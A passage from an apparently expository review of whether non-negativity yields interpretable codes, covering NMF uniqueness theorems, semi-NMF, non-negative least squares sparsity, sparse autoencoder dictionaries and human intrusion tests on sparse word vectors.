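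A seventeenth atom gives the torso somewhere to go, but the torso is then active wherever any limb is, so the factorization still isn't unique. In *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025), a separate torso atom gave an exact fit, but weak noise was enough to spread the torso over the limbs again. *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024) did recover the torso and sixteen limb positions as separate atoms, by adding a penalty on the differences between atoms. A person would probably name the torso as a part straight away, yet non-negativity doesn't single it out. (An SAE is better placed here, because its decoder offset can absorb whatever is the same in every input.)

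Pan and Doshi-Velez also found that the theorem needs more than two positions per part. For example, suppose there are two limbs with two positions each, and each limb position lights up one pixel. If the first limb's pixels are 1 and 2 and the second limb's are 3 and 4, the four possible images consist of pixels 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. One exact NMF uses the four single pixels as atoms and needs two for each image, while another uses the four complete images as atoms and needs only one. Both dictionaries are non-negative, but the dictionary of complete images gives the sparser code. Hoyer saw a larger version of this effect when he required sparse coefficients on faces.

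Real photographs don't meet Donoho and Stodden's conditions either, because no collection contains every nose with every mouth. The theorem doesn't cover data with missing combinations. It shows that NMF can find true parts in data that meets its conditions, but doesn't explain why NMF found parts in the face photographs Lee and Seung used.

### How far the codes must spread

Later work replaced the requirement of every combination with weaker assumptions, commonly separability. A code is separable if, for each atom, some data vector consists of that atom alone. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to satellite imaging, where the pure-pixel assumption is that for each material on the ground, some pixel shows only that material. A dictionary is separable if each atom has an entry that no other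 atom uses. In text, this means every topic has a word that no other topic uses. If both the dictionary and the code are separable, the NMF is identifiable.

A separable code also makes the atoms easy to find, because they are already among the data. If the coefficients of each data vector add up to 1, an algorithm can take the longest data vector as the first atom, subtract the component along that atom from all the others, and repeat. Fu and colleagues point out that this works even when the atoms have negative entries.

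Few real data sets are separable in both factors. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that a much weaker assumption is enough, which is that both factors are "sufficiently scattered". With three atoms, the condition is easy to picture. Rescale each code so that its coefficients add up to 1, and plot it as a point in a triangle with one corner per atom. A point at a corner uses one atom, and a point on a side leaves one atom out. Separability requires a point at every corner. A code is sufficiently scattered if a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose the circle that just touches the three sides. For $r$ atoms, the cone generated by the columns of $Z$ must satisfy

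$$\Big\{x\in\mathbb{R}^r_+ : \sum_i x_i\ \ge\ \sqrt{r-1}\,\|x\|_2\Big\}\subseteq \mathrm{cone}(Z).$$

A further technical condition excludes some cases where the points only just enclose this region. The rows of the dictionary have to meet the same conditions as the columns of $Z$. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) still describes this as one of the weakest conditions known to guarantee a unique NMF.

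Laurberg and colleagues give an example where a small change makes the difference. Their code has three atoms and six data vectors, and the dictionary is the same matrix turned on its side:

$$Z=D^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&1&1&\alpha&0&0\\1&\alpha&0&0&\alpha&1\\0&0&\alpha&1&1&\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the triangle, the codes are six points, two on each side. They enclose the circle with room to spare if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, but not if it is above 0.5. Laurberg and colleagues accordingly report that the factorization is unique for $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 0.3 but not for 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, the first atom is (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), and an equally exact factorization has (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1) in its dictionary instead. Both factorizations are non-negative and have the same number of zeros, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions about the data from them. At 0.3, the factorization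 is unique even though the data contain no zeros, because uniqueness depends on where the zeros are in the factors.

The factors don't need many zeros to be unique. In the random matrices that Fu and colleagues discuss, a code was very likely to be sufficiently scattered once each atom was absent from $r-1$ inputs. With 50 atoms and 500 inputs, that would mean 49 zeros per atom, or about one coefficient in ten. This is far less sparse than an SAE's code, where more than 99% of the coefficients can be zero. But an NMF can be unique only if the dictionary and the code both contain some zeros.

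Laurberg and colleagues prove that when the noise-free factorization is unique, a small amount of noise changes the best-fitting factors only slightly. Gillis and Rajkó prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine a particular atom even though others remain ambiguous. A dictionary can therefore contain some atoms that the data determine and others that are partly arbitrary, and a reader can't distinguish them by readability alone. Checking whether a factor is sufficiently scattered is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

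### Independent sources

All of these results for NMF need a non-negative dictionary. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, showed that a non-negative code can determine the factors without one if its coefficients are also statistically independent. Of the theoretical results, this comes closest to showing that a non-negative code is enough by itself.

Plumbley considers the problem of recovering hidden non-negative signals, called sources, from observed mixtures of them. The mixing weights can be positive or negative. Plumbley assumes that the sources are independent and "well grounded", meaning that each has some probability of being arbitrarily close to zero. The method first whitens the observations, transforming them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Apart from scale, the whitened data differ from the sources only by a rotation (possibly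 with a reflection). Plumbley proves that if a rotation makes every signal non-negative, it has recovered the sources, apart from their order and scale.

The case of two sources shows why. Because the sources are independent and both come close to zero, the data fill the corner where the two axes meet and run along both axes. Turning this cloud even slightly pushes some points across an axis and makes them negative. In *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, Oja and Plumbley (2004) based an algorithm on this and proved that it finds the sources.

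Whitening alone leaves every rotation possible, and here the sign constraint determines which one is correct. Ordinary ICA can usually find the rotation without a sign constraint, by using the independence of the factors.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Donoho and Stodden point out that it fails for their own images, because a limb can be in only one position at a time. The method also needs at least as many observed signals as sources, which rules out an overcomplete dictionary.

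### Semi-NMF needs at most one extra atom

Semi-NMF drops both assumptions behind these proofs, since it allows negative dictionary entries and doesn't require the coefficients to be independent. Shafran and colleagues apply semi-NMF to MLP activations, so this version matters most for language models.

The rank of a data matrix is the smallest number of atoms that can rebuild it exactly with signed coefficients. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that an exact semi-NMF needs at most one more atom than the rank.

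The proof is short. Start from any exact factorization $X=DZ$ with signed coefficients. Take one column $z$ of the code, and let $-c$ be its most negative entry, or let $c=0$ if it has none. Adding $c$ to every entry removes the negatives, but also adds $c$ times the sum of all the atoms to the reconstruction. One new atom, equal to minus that sum, cancels the error if its coefficient is $c$. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, so that $D\mathbf{1}$ is the sum of the atoms,

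$$\begin{pmatrix}D&-D\mathbf{1}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z+c\,\mathbf{1}\\c\end{pmatrix}=Dz+c\,D\mathbf{1}-c\,D\mathbf{1}=Dz.$$

The value of $c$ may differ between data vectors, but the new atom is the same for all of them, so one extra atom is enough to make the whole code non-negative.

The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to represent the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) if coefficients can be negative. If coefficients must be non-negative, a third atom is needed, such as (−1, −1), which is minus the sum of the first two.

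| Point | Signed code for (1, 0), (0, 1) | c | Non-negative code for (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Left (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Up (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Down (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |

Any three atoms whose non-negative sums fill the plane work too, including the three in the introduction, which are 120 degrees apart. With (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), for example, left is an atom and right is the sum of the other two, whereas in the first dictionary right is an atom and left is a sum. The data give no reason to prefer either dictionary.

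Gillis and Kumar also showed that the extra atom is unnecessary exactly when all the non-zero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Large data sets with both signs usually don't meet this condition. Non-negative data always do, so semi-NMF needs no more atoms than the rank to fit them exactly, while NMF can need more. *A model selection approach for clustering a multinomial sequence with non-negative factorization* (2013) notes that the swimmer matrix has rank 13 but needs 16 non-negative atoms. Semi-NMF could therefore reproduce all 256 images with 13 atoms, too few to give each limb position its own. For most non-negative data, a simple transformation of the singular value decomposition solves semi-NMF, and Gillis and Kumar write that "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table".

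The same bound applies to approximations. The best semi-NMF with $r$ atoms is at least as accurate as the best signed factorization with $r-1$. With 100 atoms, requiring non-negative coefficients therefore reduces accuracy by at most the amount that the hundredth atom adds to a signed factorization. This is consistent with the small example from Ding and colleagues, where semi-NMF was almost exactly as accurate as the singular value decomposition.

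Even with no extra atom, the dictionary isn't unique. The data whose only NMF has atoms (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) also have a semi-NMF with atoms (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 2). The data vector (0, 3, 3), which was three times one atom, is now the first new atom plus twice the second, and their first entries cancel. The new atoms generate a wider cone than the old ones, and the cone can be made wider still because semi-NMF doesn't restrict the signs of the atoms.

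In extreme cases, no best factorization exists. Gillis and Kumar consider the points (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) with only two atoms. The atoms (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit the points more closely as δ shrinks toward 0, but at δ = 0 no combination of them gives the third point. At δ = 0.01, that point is 50 times the first atom plus 50 times the second. Almost everything cancels, so the point is hardly a sum of parts, even though the code contains no negative numbers.

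Requiring only the code to be non-negative, while dictionary entries can have either sign, therefore puts almost no constraint on the factors. If the atoms of a semi-NMF are interpretable, something besides non-negativity must have helped select them.

The algorithm is one possible explanation for readable atoms. Ding and colleagues' original method starts from a k-means solution, with 0.2 added to every entry of the code. Many dictionaries may fit the data about equally well, but a search that starts from clusters of similar inputs can end near those clusters. The clustering could therefore contribute as much to the atoms' readability as the non-negativity constraint on the code.

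Another option is to look for the tightest cone that contains the data. Maurice Craig proposed this in 1994 for satellite images, where a material's spectrum often has no zeros, so plain NMF can't be unique. Fu and colleagues describe a version that fixes the total of each atom's coefficients and minimizes $\det(D^\top D)$, a measure of the volume that the atoms span. If the true code is sufficiently scattered and the true atoms are linearly independent, this recovers both factors, whatever the signs in the dictionary. In the example above, it would return the original atoms rather than (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 2). The method needs both the volume rule and a non-negative code, because non-negative coefficients define the cone.

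This result doesn't carry over to SAEs, because the atoms in an overcomplete dictionary outnumber the dimensions and so can't be linearly independent. The theorems here give no reason to expect a unique SAE dictionary, and in practice SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different atoms.

### Sign splitting keeps the code sparse

The extra-atom construction makes codes dense. Suppose a signed code uses 20 of 1,000 atoms, and its single most negative coefficient is $-c$. Adding $c$ to every entry turns that coefficient into zero and all 980 unused coefficients into $c$. With the new atom, 1,000 of the 1,001 coefficients are active. The reconstruction is the same, but the code is too dense to interpret.

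Sign splitting avoids this. Let $Z_+$ keep the positive coefficients and replace the rest with zeros, and let $Z_-$ hold the sizes of the negative ones. Then $Z=Z_+-Z_-$, and

$$DZ=\begin{pmatrix}D&-D\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}Z_+\\Z_-\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the example above, the number of active coefficients stays at 20, while the dictionary grows to at most 2,000 atoms. An atom whose coefficients never change sign needs only one copy, so the dictionary can be smaller. For the four points in the plane, splitting gives four atoms, one for each direction, and every point uses a single atom.

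A ReLU encoder can do this split in one pass, because any number $u$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. PCA can therefore be rewritten as a ReLU autoencoder with twice as many latents, a non-negative code and identical reconstructions. Its atoms are the PCA directions and their negatives. A reader could then interpret the two ends of each direction separately, but a direction that mixed several concepts before the split would still mix them afterwards.

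## Proofs about whether non-negativity produces sparse codes

The uniqueness theorems for NMF require zeros in both factors, but the NMF objective does not penalize nonzero entries. Lee and Seung's face codes still had many zeros. Forbidding negative coefficients tends to create zeros, and the reason is easy to see when the dictionary is fixed.

### Where the zeros come from

Given a dictionary $D$ and a data vector $x$, non-negative least squares (NNLS) finds the code $z\ge 0$ with the smallest squared error $\|x-Dz\|^2$. Let $r=x-Dz$ be the residual, the part of the data that the code fails to reconstruct. Raising the coefficient of atom $d_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the squared error by about $-2\varepsilon\,d_j^\top r$. At the best code no permitted change helps, so for every atom

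$$\text{either}\quad z_j>0\ \text{ and }\ d_j^\top r=0,\qquad\text{or}\quad z_j=0\ \text{ and }\ d_j^\top r\le 0.$$

If $d_j^\top r$ is negative, only a negative coefficient would reduce the error, so the constraint holds the coefficient at exactly zero.

For example, with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (−0.3, 1) has the signed code (−0.3, 1), which reconstructs it exactly. Its non-negative code is (0, 1), which leaves the residual (−0.3, 0) and a squared error of 0.09. The first atom's inner product with this residual is −0.3, so its coefficient stays at zero. The non-negative code sets this coefficient to zero for every point on or left of the vertical axis, which is half the plane, while the signed code does so only for points on the axis.

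When the atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, the NNLS code is $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$, the signed code with its negative entries replaced by zero. When atoms overlap, the other coefficients have to change too. For example, with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the point (0, 1) has the signed code (−0.75, 1.25). Setting the −0.75 to zero leaves a squared error of 0.56, but NNLS also lowers the second coefficient to 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.36.

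The conditions also limit how many atoms can be active. Every active atom is perpendicular to the residual, so if the residual isn't zero, all the active atoms lie in one hyperplane through the origin. In $n$ dimensions, such a hyperplane contains at most $n-1$ atoms unless they are specially arranged. An NNLS code for 1,000-dimensional data therefore has at most 999 active atoms, even if the dictionary has 32,768. This limit applies only when no non-negative code fits the data exactly, which depends on the dictionary.

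### When the constraint can replace a sparsity penalty

When a dictionary is overcomplete, many signed codes fit the same data, and a sparsity penalty is the usual way to choose among them. If a sparse non-negative code generated the data, the penalty is unnecessary for some dictionaries, because that code is the only non-negative one that fits.

The data vector $(1, 2, 4)$ is the atom for $t=2$ in a dictionary of atoms $(1,t,t^2)$, where $t$ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because the first entry of every atom and of the data vector is 1, the coefficients in any code for this vector add up to 1. If they are also non-negative, they work like probabilities. The average of $t$ must then be 2 and the average of $t^2$ must be 4, so the variance of $t$ is zero and all the weight is on $t=2$, however many atoms the dictionary has. A signed code can instead combine other atoms, such as −1/3 of the atom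 for $t=0$, plus the atom for $t=1$, plus 1/3 of the atom for $t=3$.

This dictionary works partly because all its atoms lie in one open half-space. That means some direction $h$ has $h^\top d_j>0$ for every atom (here, $h=(1,0,0)$ will do). Multiplying both sides of $x=Dz$ by $h$ gives

$$h^\top x=\sum_j (h^\top d_j)\,z_j.$$

The data determine the left side, so every non-negative code that fits the data has the same weighted sum of coefficients. This sum is a weighted version of the L1 penalty in an SAE, so the sign constraint already fixes roughly the quantity that the penalty would keep small.

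*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) proves that uniqueness requires the half-space condition. If the condition fails, some non-negative combination of atoms sums to zero, and adding any positive multiple of its coefficients to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, with the three atoms in a plane 120 degrees apart, the codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (1001, 1000, 1000) all reconstruct the same point.

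The half-space condition isn't enough by itself, so the theorems add different conditions to it. In 2005, David Donoho and Jared Tanner found the exact geometric condition under which choosing the non-negative code with the smallest sum recovers the sparse one. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky showed in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* (2008) that minimizing the sum can be unnecessary, because if the half-space condition holds and a sufficiently sparse non-negative code exists, it is the only non-negative code. How sparse it must be depends on how similar the atoms are to one another.

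According to Wang and colleagues, that guarantee covers a number of active atoms that grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. For dictionaries of random zeros and ones with an added row of ones, they proved that the number can grow in proportion to the dictionary's size. They also cite an earlier result that every non-negative code with up to $k$ active atoms is unique if and only if every nonzero signed code that reconstructs zero has at least $k+1$ positive and $k+1$ negative entries. In the example, the atoms for 0, 1, 2 and 3 cancel with coefficients (1, −3, 3, −1). Two are positive and two are negative, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with one active atom.

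A guarantee that covers every code with $k$ active atoms also requires at least $2k+1$ dimensions. For 64 active atoms that is 129 dimensions, far fewer than language model activations usually have, so the number of dimensions is not the obstacle for SAEs.

These results assume that the dictionary can reproduce the data exactly. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, studied noisy data, where it also matters how far inside the half-space the atoms lie. For unit-length atoms, they measure this by the margin

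$$\tau_0=\max_{\|h\|=1}\ \min_j\ h^\top d_j,$$

which is also the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the atoms. If a non-negative code has coefficients that add up to $T$, its reconstruction has a length of at least $\tau_0T$. With a large margin, a code can't use large coefficients that mostly cancel to fit the noise. Slawski and Hein proved that NNLS then performs about as well as the lasso, the standard regression method with an L1 penalty, though the strongest version of this result needs a further condition on the dictionary.

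However, NNLS can leave small positive coefficients on atoms that weren't used to generate the data. Slawski and Hein recommend removing small coefficients with a threshold, because their theorem bounds the sum of these coefficients but doesn't guarantee that they are zero. In *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016), the error bound for noisy data also depends on how much $h^\top d_j$ varies between atoms. The conditions for the guarantee are easier to satisfy when these values are similar.

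NMF always meets the half-space condition because its atoms have no negative entries, so $h=(1,1,\dots,1)$ works. Lee and Seung scaled each atom's entries to add up to 1, so the coefficients for a face add up to the total brightness of its reconstruction. This may help explain the zeros in their codes. But the margin can be small. If 49 atoms covered separate regions of the face, they would be perpendicular, and the margin would be only 1/7. Dividing faces cleanly into parts would therefore weaken the effect that lets non-negativity replace a penalty.

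### Why trained SAEs probably fail the half-space condition

An SAE's atoms can have entries of either sign, so nothing guarantees that they lie in a half-space. Even one atom $d$ and its opposite $-d$ violate the condition, since $h^\top d$ and $-h^\top d$ can't both be positive. If every atom has an opposite, as after sign splitting, the non-negativity constraint doesn't change which data the dictionary can reconstruct. Slawski and Hein point out that even without opposites, if an overcomplete dictionary fails the condition and its atoms aren't specially arranged, non-negative codes can fit any data vector perfectly, including pure noise.

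The atoms of a wide dictionary with random directions almost certainly don't all lie in one half-space. Wang and colleagues quote a formula for the chance that $N$ random Gaussian atoms in $n$ dimensions do, which equals the chance that $N-1$ fair coin flips give fewer than $n$ heads. This chance is 3/4 for three atoms in a plane and about 1 in 1,900 for 40 atoms in 10 dimensions. SAE dictionaries often have more than four atoms per dimension.

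Trained atoms aren't random, but there is a more direct reason to expect that they won't all lie in one half-space. If they did, every reconstruction would be on the same side of the decoder offset, and the SAE would do badly on any data on the other side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an idealized SAE that finds the best possible codes. With enough atoms and a penalty close to zero, its best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Unless much of the data sits at a single point, the geometric median has data on all sides, so the SAE needs atoms that don't all fit in one half-space.

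*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement on trained SAEs. It found that many dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, form nearly opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder atoms, then kept each latent's highest score. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, for Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and across layers. Near-duplicate latents could also score high, but Sun and colleagues didn't find any.

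A score above 0.9 means the cosine between the two atoms is below −0.9. Such a pair doesn't strictly violate the half-space condition, but the midpoint between the atoms is at most 0.22 from the origin, so the margin is also at most 0.22. At a cosine of −0.99, the limit falls to 0.07. Sun and colleagues didn't test the half-space condition, but anyone with the decoder weights could do so by computing the margin, which Slawski and Hein recommend doing before using NNLS.

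The pairs seem to come from the activations rather than from an accident of training. When Sun and colleagues took the directions spanned by the dense latents out of Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense latents. The activations apparently vary both ways along these directions on many tokens, which would explain the pairs.

### Half the units or one in five hundred

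Even a dictionary that meets the half-space condition can have many active atoms. Slawski and Hein consider perpendicular atoms and data that consist only of Gaussian noise. Each coefficient is the ReLU of a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so on average half of the atoms are active.

SAE codes are far sparser. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64 uses 0.2% of them, whereas half would be 16,384. The sparsity penalty can make up the difference. For perpendicular unit atoms and the SAE objective with penalty weight $\lambda$, the best non-negative code is

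$$z_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(d_j^\top x-\lambda/2\right).$$

The sign constraint alone puts the cutoff at zero, and the penalty raises it to $\lambda/2$. If the values of $d_j^\top x$ follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the cutoff must be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for only 0.2% of them to be active. A signed code with the same penalty would also keep large negative values, so 0.4% would be active. In this simple case, the sign constraint halves the number of active latents, while the penalty reduces it by a factor of about 250.

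The exact numbers won't hold for a real SAE, because its overcomplete dictionary can't have perpendicular atoms and its activations aren't Gaussian noise. But the gap is so large that non-negativity is very unlikely to account for most of an SAE's sparsity.

### Separating independent factors

Non-negativity might make units easier to interpret without making them sparse. Neuroscientists have long wondered why some brain cells respond to a single variable, such as an animal's position, while others respond to mixtures. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington et al., 2022) offers an explanation based on the facts that firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy. It proves that, under these constraints, the linear code that uses the least energy to represent statistically independent factors gives each factor its own units.

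Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with an exact condition that applies to any dataset. Their model encodes a list of factors $s$ and must recover them perfectly:

$$z=W_{\text{in}}s+b_{\text{in}},\qquad s=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z\ge 0.$$

Among all the solutions, they look for the one that minimizes

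$$\big\langle\|z\|^2\big\rangle+\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\right),$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the data. A solution is modular if each unit depends on at most one factor.

Without $z\ge 0$, modular solutions would have no advantage. Rotating the code and adjusting the weights to match would mix the factors across units, but the solution would be equally good and use the same energy. Non-negativity changes this because each unit needs an offset large enough to keep its activity from going below zero, and the offset uses energy.

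Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1, with a mean of 0. A unit for one factor needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, which adds 1 to its average squared activity, so two separate units add 2 in total. If both factors are sometimes at −1 together, a unit that carries their sum needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, more than the separate units add. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1, which adds 1, less than the separate units add. The two options add the same amount when the mixed unit's offset is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

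The general theorem also accounts for correlations. Let $\bar s$ be the factors with their means subtracted, and flip signs where needed so that each factor's minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The best solution is modular if and only if every non-zero list of weights $w$ satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i w^\top\bar s^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle\;>\;\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2.$$

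In the example, this means that a rubber band stretched around the data must enclose a circle of radius 1. Data filling a square easily meets this condition, and still meets it if all four corners are cut off by the same amount, until the cuts reach the circle. The geometry resembles that of the "sufficiently scattered" condition for NMF, although the two theories concern different problems.

Removing points from the middle of the square doesn't change the rubber band. The factors can also be dependent, as long as the data include every combination of their highest and lowest values. Donoho and Stodden's theorem instead required every combination of positions.

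Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues built a dataset whose best representation was modular until they removed one critical data point, after which it had mixed units. Across many generated datasets, their inequalities correctly predicted which representations would be modular, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

They also tested nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, different hidden units came to represent the two answers. Excluding corner combinations from the data caused much more mixing than excluding the diagonal, and more than adding correlations that left the range intact. The separation disappeared without the biological constraints, but those include the penalties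 as well as non-negativity, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of non-negativity alone.

This theory is the best mathematical argument that non-negativity itself can produce readable units. The codes don't have to be sparse. In the example, a unit for one factor is zero only when that factor is at its minimum. But the argument requires the energy penalty, because without it a mixed unit could have an offset large enough to keep it non-negative. It also depends on the factors being the concepts a person would want to read.

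Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extended the result in *Convex Efficient Coding* to data in which the factors' directions aren't perpendicular. They describe their condition as the first that is both necessary and sufficient for recovering the true factors in a form of semi-NMF. Plain semi-NMF has many solutions, and this form uses penalties on activity and weights to select among them. Overlapping directions can mix factors that would otherwise separate, or separate factors that would otherwise mix. The theorem still requires the factors' directions to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover superposition.

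### What the SAE objective favors

Dorrell applies similar reasoning to the SAE objective, with an L1 penalty and a dictionary that can be overcomplete. In the simplest case, the data vary along a single line. With a very small penalty, the total activity is almost the sum of the distances from the data to the offset, so the best offset is the median. If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum, all the other values are on one side of it, and one atom is enough. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two opposite atoms. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that opposite pairs are common among dense latents.

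A non-negative code is therefore no less compact than a signed one for a concept that is usually absent and sometimes present. But it needs two atoms for a variable that is usually neutral and occasionally positive or negative, even if the positive and negative values are rare. Zhu and colleagues' complaint about fragmentation applies to variables like this.

For dictionaries with more atoms, Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal set of latents must satisfy. Sparse, independent features satisfy them because switching one off doesn't restrict the range of the others. Hierarchical features violate them. For example, every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent would always be off when the "dog" latent is off, and an optimal dictionary can't contain both. It can replace "dog" with latents for separate breeds, or keep a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors. Researchers have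 seen both patterns in trained SAEs and call them feature splitting and feature absorption, respectively. A latent for all dogs except labradors is harder to interpret than one for all dogs, so the optimal solution to the SAE objective isn't always the most interpretable one.

Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the SAE's training data, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The test supports the theory, though the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal codes rather than the ones an encoder computes in a single pass.

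As the dictionary grows, the L1 penalty favors more specific atoms. To reconstruct the point (1, 1), the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) need a total activity of 2, but a single unit-length atom pointing at it needs only 1.41. With unlimited atoms, an optimal code can use just one atom for each data vector, and data vectors can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from the offset. The same argument works for signed codes, except that one atom can represent data in both directions along a line. The penalty and the width of the dictionary therefore cause the tendency toward one atom per input, and non-negativity does not prevent it.

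## Human reading tests on word vectors and text representations

From about 2012, language researchers asked people to judge codes much like those of today's SAEs. They worked with word vectors, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn them from large collections of text, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The numbers can be positive or negative and, unlike pixels, don't form an image, so to find out what a dimension means, a reader has to look at the words with the highest values on it.

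### The word intrusion test

The usual test is a version of the intrusion test that Jonathan Chang and colleagues used for topic models in 2009. For word vectors, people see the four words with the highest values on a dimension, mixed with one intruder from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking, and try to spot the intruder. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) gives the example "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants", where "devote" is the intruder. If the top words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and a guess is right one time in five.

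Experimenters often require the intruder to rank in the top 10% on some other dimension, presumably to exclude odd words that never score highly on anything. Some questions are much harder than the one about insects. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) includes one with the words "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", where the intruder is "identity".

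Ordinary word vectors usually do badly on this test, but that is weak evidence that negative numbers make dimensions hard to read. Skip-gram, one of the word2vec methods, learns by predicting which words occur near each other. Its predictions depend only on dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "Paris" is (0, 1), rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both words score highly on the second dimension. Both versions give the same predictions, so the method doesn't favor the readable one.

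A sparsity penalty would favor the unrotated version, because the absolute values for each word add up to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. A ban on negative numbers would also favor the unrotated version, because the rotated one contains a negative number. So when a constrained code scores better than dense word vectors in a reading test, it is being compared with vectors whose axes are more or less arbitrary, and either constraint could explain the better score.

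### Sparse codes with and without negative numbers

In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), which factorizes word co-occurrence statistics using a non-negative code and an L1 penalty. *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports an accuracy of 92% for NNSE's dimensions on the intrusion test. NNSE introduced both constraints at once, so their effects can't be separated using this score.

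Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to four existing sets of word vectors, using dictionaries 10 or 20 times as wide as the original vectors. They tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set, which gave 100 questions for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse codes. Three judges answered 57% of the questions correctly on average for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse codes.

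The codes that the judges saw could have negative entries, though later papers sometimes cite this result in support of non-negativity. Faruqui and colleagues also made non-negative codes, as a step toward vectors of zeros and ones, but didn't show them to the judges. Their experiment is evidence that sparsity and a wide dictionary can make dimensions easier to read without non-negativity.

The sparse codes didn't give a person much less to read for each word, either. For GloVe, 91% of the 3,000 entries were zero, which left about 270 active entries per word, compared with 300 in the original vectors. But each dimension was now active for only about one word in eleven, so its top words could be more alike.

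In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) argue for non-negativity based on how people describe things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. They trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. Its 1,000 hidden units take values between 0 and 1. Besides reconstruction error, they penalized units that were too active on average, and added a penalty of $z(1-z)$ for each value $z$. This penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each unit to be clearly on or off.

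Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, using 1,000 dimensions for both. On codes made from GloVe vectors, people found the intruder 68% of the time with SPINE and 28% with sparse coding. The SPINE paper describes both codes as non-negative. If that is right, non-negativity can't explain the 40-point difference, and a code can be non-negative, sparse and overcomplete and still be nearly unreadable.

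Part of the difference may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that predicts human judgments. For sparse coding, they used the recommended settings, which its designers had chosen for performance on a word-similarity task.

The number of units also mattered when the code stayed non-negative. SPINE's dimensions became less interpretable with 500 units and more interpretable with 2,000 or more, but at those larger sizes the vectors were much less useful for other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the extreme case each word could have its own dimension. Such a code would be perfectly readable but would contain no information about which words are similar.

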